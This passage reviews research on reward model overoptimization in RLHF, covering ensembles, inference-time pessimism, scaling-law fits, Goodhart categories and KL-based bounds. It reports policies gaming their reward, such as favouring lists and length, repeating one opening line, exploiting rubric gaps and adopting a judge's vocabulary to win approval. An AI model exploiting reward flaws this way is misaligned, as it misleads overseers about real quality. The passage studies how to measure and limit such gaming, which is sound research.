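More data of the same kind may not help if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomized data. The optimizer chooses the most extreme treatment, where data are sparse. The model can predict an arbitrarily large benefit there, although the real benefit is zero.

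### Ensembles of reward models

Both subtraction and shrinkage require a standard deviation for the error in each response's estimated reward. A single reward model does not supply one, so developers often estimate it from how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a setup modelled on that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. To imitate disagreement between human judges, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in some experiments. They then trained five proxy reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

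- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus half the variance

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a search of about 8.4 nats, optimizing the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance produced no overoptimization. Optimizing the mean led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

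These penalties are much smaller than a look-elsewhere correction would be. The lowest of five independent normal scores averages 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, while the expected maximum of 12,500 draws is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. The minimum rule subtracts roughly the same amount at every n, yet it prevented overoptimization over the whole range tested. It plausibly worked by changing which responses won, and a moderate penalty on disagreement can be enough to do that. This would not mean that the winners' scores were accurate forecasts.

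In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less favourable results with real preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when scoring the same 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

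Ensembles of five reward models did better when the members had different pretraining seeds. In summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the base policy on 90 per cent of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. All of these used the largest proxy models, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores. Subtracting a standard deviation made little further difference, and the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues compared at most 64 responses per prompt, and this smaller search may partly explain why their results differ from those of Coste and colleagues.

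The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these outputs highly, so there was little disagreement to penalize. When the members agree exactly on a wrong score, the standard deviation is zero, and subtracting any multiple of it leaves the score unchanged.

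*RewardUQ* (2026) warns that arbitrary constants in the models' scores can also inflate the standard deviations. Human comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between scores, so each model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. If these constants had a standard deviation of 2 across models, the uncertainties of options A and B would appear to be 2.00 and 2.06 instead of 0.1 and 0.5. Both would receive almost the same penalty, and B would win again. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the scores for each pair towards a sum of zero.

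### Limiting the search without an ensemble

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, control the overestimate without estimating the uncertainty of individual responses. They start from ε, the root-mean-square reward error over the base policy's responses. Optimization makes some of these responses more likely, and C is the average factor by which it does so, taken over the responses that the optimized policy writes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the optimized policy's average error is at most

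ε × √C.

For best-of-n with continuous ranks, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With 1,000 responses the bound is 22ε, compared with 3.24ε for normal errors with mean zero. The bound is higher because it holds for any distribution of errors, including those with rare, very large ones. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss from best-of-n does grow roughly as √n.

Their algorithm, inference-time pessimism, penalizes large values of C. It has three steps.

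1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of (score − λ)/β is 1, counting scores below the cutoff as zero. The constant β sets the degree of caution.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to (score − λ)/β, and return the first one accepted.

If a base policy has four equally likely responses with scores of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.25, the cutoff is 0.25. The algorithm returns the top response about three-quarters of the time and the second about a quarter of the time, whereas best-of-n with a large n nearly always returns the top one. With a smaller β, the algorithm would return the top response more often.

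Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the base policy. However many responses it draws, inference-time pessimism limits this factor to about R/β, where R is the highest possible reward. This in effect caps the number of trials. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, the method's loss compared with a good reference policy is proportional to ε, the best rate any algorithm can guarantee. Even with the best n, best-of-n can guarantee only a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), which is ten times larger at ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

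The experiments used questions with checkable answers from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (only the mathematics and chemistry questions) and MATH (harder mathematics problems). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, a small model called Phi-3-Mini. Each cell lists the result for best-of-n with 8,192 responses, then the result for inference-time pessimism.

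| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Pessimism scores higher than best-of-n in eight of the twelve cases, though many of the differences are not statistically significant. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than not searching. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues reported its results for the best β but did not tune the number of responses for best-of-n.

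Two papers from 2026 again penalize individual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward and then applies best-of-n, using GSM8K and two other reasoning benchmarks. The estimate is meant to be high for responses unlike the base policy's typical ones. Such a penalty could in principle catch errors that a whole ensemble shares, because an answer can be unusual even if every reward model gives it a high score.

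*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One of its two derivations assumes that an adversary can distort this distribution but pays a cost for the KL divergence of the distortion. If the distribution is normal, the resulting effective reward is

mean − (θ/2) × variance,

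where θ is larger the more cheaply the adversary can distort the distribution. With θ = 1 this is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used. θ expresses how far the developer distrusts the reward model, and the number of responses does not enter the formula.

Coste, Eisenstein, Huang and their colleagues did not vary their penalties with the number of responses, n, either, so their results do not directly test Dearnaley's proposal. A direct test would increase the penalty with n in proportion to the expected maximum, and compare the gold reward at each n with that from the best fixed penalty.

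## The 2022 measurements of reward model overoptimization

Best-of-n sampling directly tests the trials account, because the experimenter knows how many draws the policy made. If counting draws were enough, one could predict how far the gold reward falls short of the proxy reward from n and the size of the reward errors. Gao and colleagues measured both rewards for values of n up to 60,000, in the experiment that produced the sponge and tornado answers.

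### A reward model in place of human judges

The base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained to imitate human-written answers. For each of 100,000 comparisons, it wrote two responses to the same prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which one was preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

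The response with the higher gold score always won the comparison, so the labels contained no random noise and all the reward error came from what the proxy had failed to learn. The design also leaves out any difference between what human judges prefer and what people really want, and Gao and colleagues call this omission its main limitation.

### Two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n they fitted

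gold reward = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning

gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. α describes the early gain and β the later loss.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different functional forms. They chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope there extrapolated less well.

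The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak gold reward, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold reward is β × d. Beyond the peak, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at 2.7 times the peak distance.

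β fell smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, so the whole benefit of a larger model appeared in β. Small changes in β move the reinforcement learning peak considerably because its distance grows exponentially with α/β. If α/β is 3, reducing β by a tenth moves the reinforcement learning peak from 55 nats to 106, but a best-of-n peak only from 2.25 nats to 2.8.

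### What the number of draws predicts

In the normal model, the winner's proxy reward, gold reward and reward error are all proportional to m(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. To compare this with the fitted curve, we need to express m(n) as a function of d.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | m(n) | m(n)/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
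| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

The ratio hardly changes, so the normal model predicts that all three quantities grow almost linearly with d. The gold reward should be about

1.3 × σ × ρ × d,

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among responses to one prompt and ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward before any selection. This is the best-of-n formula with α = 1.3σρ and β = 0, and it never falls.

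The measured gold reward does fall, and a better count of the trials would not explain why. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of trials, but as long as gold reward and error are jointly normal, this moves the policy back along the straight line without bending it. The β term therefore measures an effect that the number of trials doesn't account for.

A correction fitted only to the linear part of the gap between proxy and gold reward misses more of the gap as the search gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the proxy reward equals d, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. At n = 10 the gap is 0.52, of which 0.24 is the linear part and 0.28 comes from the β term. The gold reward peaks at 0.80 when n is about 147. By n = 60,000 it has fallen to 0.53 and the gap has grown to 2.63. The linear part is then 0.63, so the correction would remove less than a quarter of the gap.

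The proxy rewards did not quite follow the normal model either. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for them, and a straight line in d fitted poorly. The curve of best-of-n proxy rewards flattened slightly as d increased, whereas the rising ratio in the table implies that it should steepen slightly. This suggests that the upper tail of the proxy rewards was somewhat thinner than a normal tail.

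### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using a classification from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The classification divides the ways a proxy can fail under optimization into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when optimization selects for noise along with quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. It is also the kind that a trials factor addresses. Gao and colleagues identify regressional Goodhart in their fitted curves with the difference between the proxy reward's slope and α.

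Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the proxy and the goal are related differently. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The relationship itself may also change, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument was designed for and the readings become too low. For a reward model, the training data might contain only cases where longer answers are better, so the model keeps giving higher scores as answers get longer. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the β term, though they note that a different distribution of errors could also make the gold reward fall.

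Best-of-n can produce extremal errors even though the base policy wrote both the candidates and the training responses, because the winning candidate is very unusual. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 responses, of which about 180 rank in the top thousandth for their own prompt and about three in the top sixty-thousandth. The reward model was therefore trained on almost no responses as extreme as the winners of a search over 60,000 candidates. A trials factor cannot correct for extremal errors because it is valid only if errors at the top follow the same distribution as errors elsewhere.

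Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests. Similarly, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, even though length itself doesn't improve them. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. A trials factor could plausibly correct for it in best-of-n, which only selects among finished answers. Reinforcement learning can make the answers longer without making them more informative, so a correlation measured on the base policy's answers no longer applies.

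Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator selects for a score that equals the regulator's goal plus noise, while the agent selects for its own goal multiplied by that same noise. If the noise averages zero, the agent's measure is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over all cases, so a check before selection would show no correlation. But the regulator keeps the cases where the noise is high, and the correlation is positive among those cases. No trials factor applies, since the errors are no longer due to chance. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

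### Why KL divergence is not a count of trials

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward peaked at a much higher divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same difference. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous update's policy. If every update adds about the same distance, then d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that number. This is roughly what Gao and colleagues observed.

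KL divergence also increases when the policy changes in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers begins with a stock phrase, and training produces a policy that always begins with it but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the same as for best-of-n with about 2,700 responses, even though training has not searched for better answers. Very little of best-of-n's KL divergence is unrelated to reward. Beirami and colleagues conclude that its trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is very good even below n = 1,000.

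Converting the divergence of a reinforcement learning run into a number of draws gives absurd results. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, and its gold reward dropped below zero once its divergence from the base policy passed about 200 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ responses to reach that divergence. The normal model would predict a largest error of about 20 standard deviations among that many draws.

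Even between runs of the same method, the KL divergence is a poor guide to overoptimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized at divergences where models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy far from its base performed well because the reward model had been made pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent over 30 training steps, at a logged KL divergence below 0.01. Best-of-2 already has a divergence of 0.19 nats. (Some training programs log the divergence per token and others per response, which can change the figure by a factor of several hundred.)

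The proxy reward is a better common scale for the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later reached a higher peak. The normal model partly explains the similarity, because in that model the expected error depends on the winning proxy reward and not on the number of draws.

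### Policy size, data and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization, but it did not exploit the reward model sooner, as they had expected it would. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but for best-of-n the result fits the trials account, in which the gap depends on the number of draws and the variances but not directly on the size of the policy.

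The amount of training data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data did not help, as one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 comparisons. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed no clear trend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed a dependence on the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

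Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy close to its base. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, since gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Proxy reward at that divergence was higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues later found that a small KL penalty helped ensembles avoid overoptimization. The two results are compatible if the penalty simply kept the policy from passing the peak in gold reward.

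### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first training a reward model. For each pair of responses, it makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the base policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. The gold reward was the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

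The win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, which is a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so these data do not favour either formula over the other.

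This result is hard to explain with the trials account because DPO's policy does not generate candidates for a reward model to score, so there is no n to count. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute the result to the small number of constraints that the comparisons impose. Suppose two judges disagree about responses A and B, and nobody has judged response C. If the base policy assigns A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C, provided the second policy also writes A and B equally often. In a small artificial problem with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that the data did not cover.

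The smallest DPO policy overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. In DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models reduce overoptimization. The DPO result therefore need not contradict their 2022 result on policy size. Summary length does not fully explain the decline, which continued after a correction for length.

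### Retraining on fresh comparisons

A physicist can check a suspicious peak by collecting new data. The equivalent for a reward model is to collect comparisons on the optimized policy's latest answers, retrain the model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with unchanged α and β, each round adds (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

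gold reward = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd × ln k over k rounds. It reduces the loss from β but leaves the regressional part of the gap unchanged. The benefit shrinks with each round, from 0.69βd in the second to 0.41βd in the third and 0.29βd in the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining over four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and improvements levelled off after about three rounds, in rough agreement with the formula. The best method trained each new reward model on all comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original state.

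But the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, and in that setting its prediction failed. The continued policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, so later rounds had little variation to learn from. Even when new comparisons correct a reward model, they may not repair a policy that has already optimized the model's errors.

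### Reward models that write their verdicts

Many newer reward models are language models that read two responses and write which one is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to train story-writing policies. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings.

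The reasoning judges were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories at every size, but the judges that answered immediately trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. These results suggest otherwise, and they also mean that an error variance measured on ordinary responses may not describe the errors a policy will find.

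Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. Policy size had a clearer effect than in 2022. With reasoning judges, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130, the one with 4 billion at about step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues measured this in training steps, so the larger policies may have peaked earlier because they changed more per step. Weakening the KL constraint raised the gold rating over the range tested, as one would expect if those runs had not yet passed their peak.

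The gold judge may have been easy to mislead. In one setting, 94 per cent of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating peaked. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared preferences with the smaller non-reasoning judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different large model to compare the two groups of stories, it preferred the group from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

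Other developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric-based rewards show the same rise and decline on prompts unlike those in training. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the base model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent. The rubric left out important kinds of failure, so even a judge that applied it correctly would have rewarded the wrong answers.

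## Counting trials by information in a 2026 scaling study

Counting the regions of an action space gives an upper limit on the overestimate, but a policy may search only a few of those regions. Another approach is to ignore the space and measure how strongly the policy's choice depends on the reward errors. If the errors average zero and don't influence the choice, the chosen action's expected error is zero, however many actions were available.

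### How much a choice depends on noise

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, developed this approach for analysts who compute many results and report one. Each result is a true value plus noise, and the bias is the average noise in the result that the analyst reports. Suppose the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Then

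bias ≤ τ × √(2 × I),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the noise and the analyst's choice. Mutual information measures how much knowing one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent.

If the analyst chooses a result before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias. If the analyst reports the highest of m equally good results, I is ln m, which gives the familiar bound τ√(2 ln m). Less greedy rules have lower bounds. If the analyst picks at random among the top 10 of 1,000 results instead of reporting the highest, I is ln(1,000/10), so the bound falls from 3.72τ to 3.03τ. The actual bias falls from 3.24τ to 2.64τ.

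Real differences between results also reduce I, because they make the winner more predictable. If one of 1,000 results has a true value 4τ above the rest, it wins about 76 per cent of the time. I is then about 2.2 nats and the bound is 2.1τ, while the actual bias is about 1.1τ. In Russo and Zou's simulations, the bound and the bias also shrank as the real effect grew.

A choice can depend heavily on the data without causing bias. For example, a biologist might report the average level of whichever biomarker varies most. If the measurements are normally distributed, that average is unbiased, because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent.

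### The same bound for a policy

A developer cannot easily measure I for a reward model, because that would mean retraining the model many times to see how the policy's choice changes with the errors. The KL divergence from the base policy is much easier to measure, and it gives a bound of the same form. Assume that the errors average zero over the base policy's responses. A standard inequality then states that for any t > 0,

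t × overestimate ≤ KL + ln(average of e^(t × error) over the base policy's responses).

If the errors have light tails, the last term is at most t²τ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the best t, as in the earlier proof of the bound √(2 ln n), gives

overestimate ≤ τ × √(2 × KL).

The KL divergence replaces ln n. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the bound for the gain in any light-tailed reward, and the same bound holds for the reward error.

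Best-of-n comes close to this bound when all the responses are equally good. At a divergence of 10 nats, the bound is 4.47τ. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces that divergence and an average error of 4.27τ.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average error of the winner (τ) | KL bound (τ) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 368 |
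| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 3,679 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 22,073 |

With normal errors, a policy reaches the bound if it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(t × error). This raises the average error to tτ² and gives a KL divergence of t²τ²/2 nats from the original policy. The same policy is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the responses are equally good. If they differ in quality, the overestimate is smaller. For the best of 60,000 responses, it is 3.02τ when gold reward and error have equal variances.

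### Exp(KL) as a number of trials

The bound equals √(2 ln N) standard deviations with N = exp(KL), so exp(KL) acts as an effective number of trials. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, arrive at the same number from a different problem. A developer who has only the base policy's responses can estimate the optimized policy's average gold reward by weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that many more than exp(KL) responses are enough for this and many fewer are not, provided that the logarithm of the ratio is usually close to its average. At 10 nats, the base policy would have to write about 22,000 responses to include a fair sample of what the optimized policy writes.

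For best-of-n, exp(KL) is about n/e, so it undercounts the draws by a factor of 2.7. It also has to be used in the formula √(2 ln N) rather than as the number of draws in an exact expected maximum. For best-of-60,000, exp(KL) is about 22,000, and the expected maximum of 22,000 normal draws is only about 4.04, compared with 4.27 for 60,000 draws.

Huang and colleagues use a more pessimistic count in their bound, the average probability ratio C. It is about n/2 for best-of-n, but for other policies it can be far larger than exp(KL). Suppose the base policy flips a fair coin 1,000 times and the optimized policy does the same with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Then exp(KL) is about 6 × 10⁸ and C is about 10¹⁷. The larger count protects against rare, very large errors, which the KL bound assumes do not occur.

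Exp(KL) requires no length scale or number of dimensions because it depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on the distances between them. The robot arm has a range of 90 degrees and a length scale of 0.9 degrees. If its base policy chooses angles uniformly and its optimized policy chooses angles around the highest peak of the error curve with a standard deviation of 0.35 degrees, the KL divergence is 4.1 nats. The bound on the average error is then 2.9τ, and the actual average is about 2.35τ. In the ten-dimensional cube, a policy that settles around the highest peak with a standard deviation of an eighth of a length scale has a divergence of 29.6 nats. The bound is 7.7τ and the actual error is about 7.4τ. The length scale and the dimension matter only because they determine how narrowly the policy has to choose to stay on a peak.

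This simple bound is loose for narrow policies. If the arm narrows its choices to a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the bound rises to 3.9τ, although the highest error on the curve averages 2.55τ. For a policy that always picks one exact angle, the KL divergence is infinite, so the bound is useless.

The stock phrase that accounted for 6.9 nats in the earlier example adds nothing to the mutual information, because the policy would have adopted it whatever the errors were. But mutual information covers only errors that would change if the developer retrained the reward model on new data, so it leaves out errors that every such model shares, such as a preference for long answers. The KL bound covers those shared errors too, as long as τ includes them.

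A small KL divergence is not necessarily safe, either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the bound limits how far proxy and gold reward can differ but does not rank policies by how much they exploit the proxy. A policy may move far from the base policy in directions where the proxy is accurate, or move only slightly and reach a flaw in the proxy. Wahi also considers systems that rewrite their own instructions. In one, a new instruction led the system to adopt a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without changing its precision at finding defects. Limiting the length of such instructions gives no useful bound on the KL divergence, since one line can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

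### Weighting the places searched

A Bonferroni correction treats all the places searched alike, even if the experimenter expected the effect in one of them. Rédei and Gömöri (2023), in *Entropic taming of the Look Elsewhere Effect*, propose a correction that uses such expectations. If ρ(t) is the prior probability that the effect is at place t, and there are N places, they divide the required significance level by

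1 + (N − 1)/(N ln N) × H/ρ(t),

where H is the entropy of the prior, the sum of −ρ ln ρ over all the places. For a uniform prior, H is ln N and ρ(t) is 1/N, so the factor is N, as in the Bonferroni correction. If the experimenter is certain of the place beforehand, H is zero and the factor is 1.

The study gives the example of a coin that may become biased towards heads at one of 100 temperatures. The prior gives 90 per cent to 50 degrees and 5 per cent to 25 degrees, and splits the last 5 per cent equally among the other 98. Nine heads in ten flips has a local p-value of 0.0107. At a significance level of 0.03, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0003, which even ten heads would not reach. The entropic correction requires one below 0.026 at 50 degrees, where nine heads would be significant, and below 0.008 at 25 degrees, where they would not. At the other temperatures its trials factor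 is about 264, so it is stricter there than Bonferroni, whose factor is 100.

In this example, however, the correction does not keep the overall false-alarm rate at 3 per cent. The thresholds for the 100 temperatures add up to 0.045, so independent tests with continuous p-values would give a false alarm about 4.5 per cent of the time. Rédei and Gömöri leave open whether their correction performs better than Bonferroni in general, and do not know how to extend it to a continuous range.

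A simpler rule divides the significance level at each place by 1/ρ(t), where ρ(t) is that place's share of the permitted false alarms. The thresholds then add up to exactly 0.03. This rule also agrees with the KL count. If a policy always gives one response, which the base policy gives with probability ρ, the KL divergence is ln(1/ρ) and exp(KL) is 1/ρ. For a single chosen response, exp(KL) is therefore a Bonferroni factor with the base policy as the prior.

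### A limit set by the comparisons

The KL bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the error, so it also limits how much real improvement a policy can achieve. Aouad and colleagues combine it with a limit set by the amount of training data. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. The training data are M comparisons between responses, and the optimized policy may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that

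gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the inequality used above, with gold reward in place of error. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Whatever the results, a response that appears in none of the comparisons has an expected reward equal to the average, so choosing it gains nothing. If rewards are measured relative to the average, the gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of zero and the rewards of the admissible compared responses. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, so the usual bound on a maximum gives the term ln(1 + 2pM). Random mistakes in the labels do not change the bound.

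Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the bound. With M comparisons, a developer can rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, so 300,000 comparisons rank about 775 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws exp(K) of the admissible responses at random and returns the highest-ranked. For large K and M, the gain approaches σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

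The 2026 study recommends letting K grow like ln(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, the policy could move 2.3 nats further, which in best-of-n means drawing ten times as many responses. The right starting level is much less certain. In practice p is unknown, and even with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 13.3 nats in the upper bound (the best of about 1.6 million responses) but 6.7 nats in the construction (the best of about 2,100).

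### Testing the square root of log M

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model, 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labelled pairs. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

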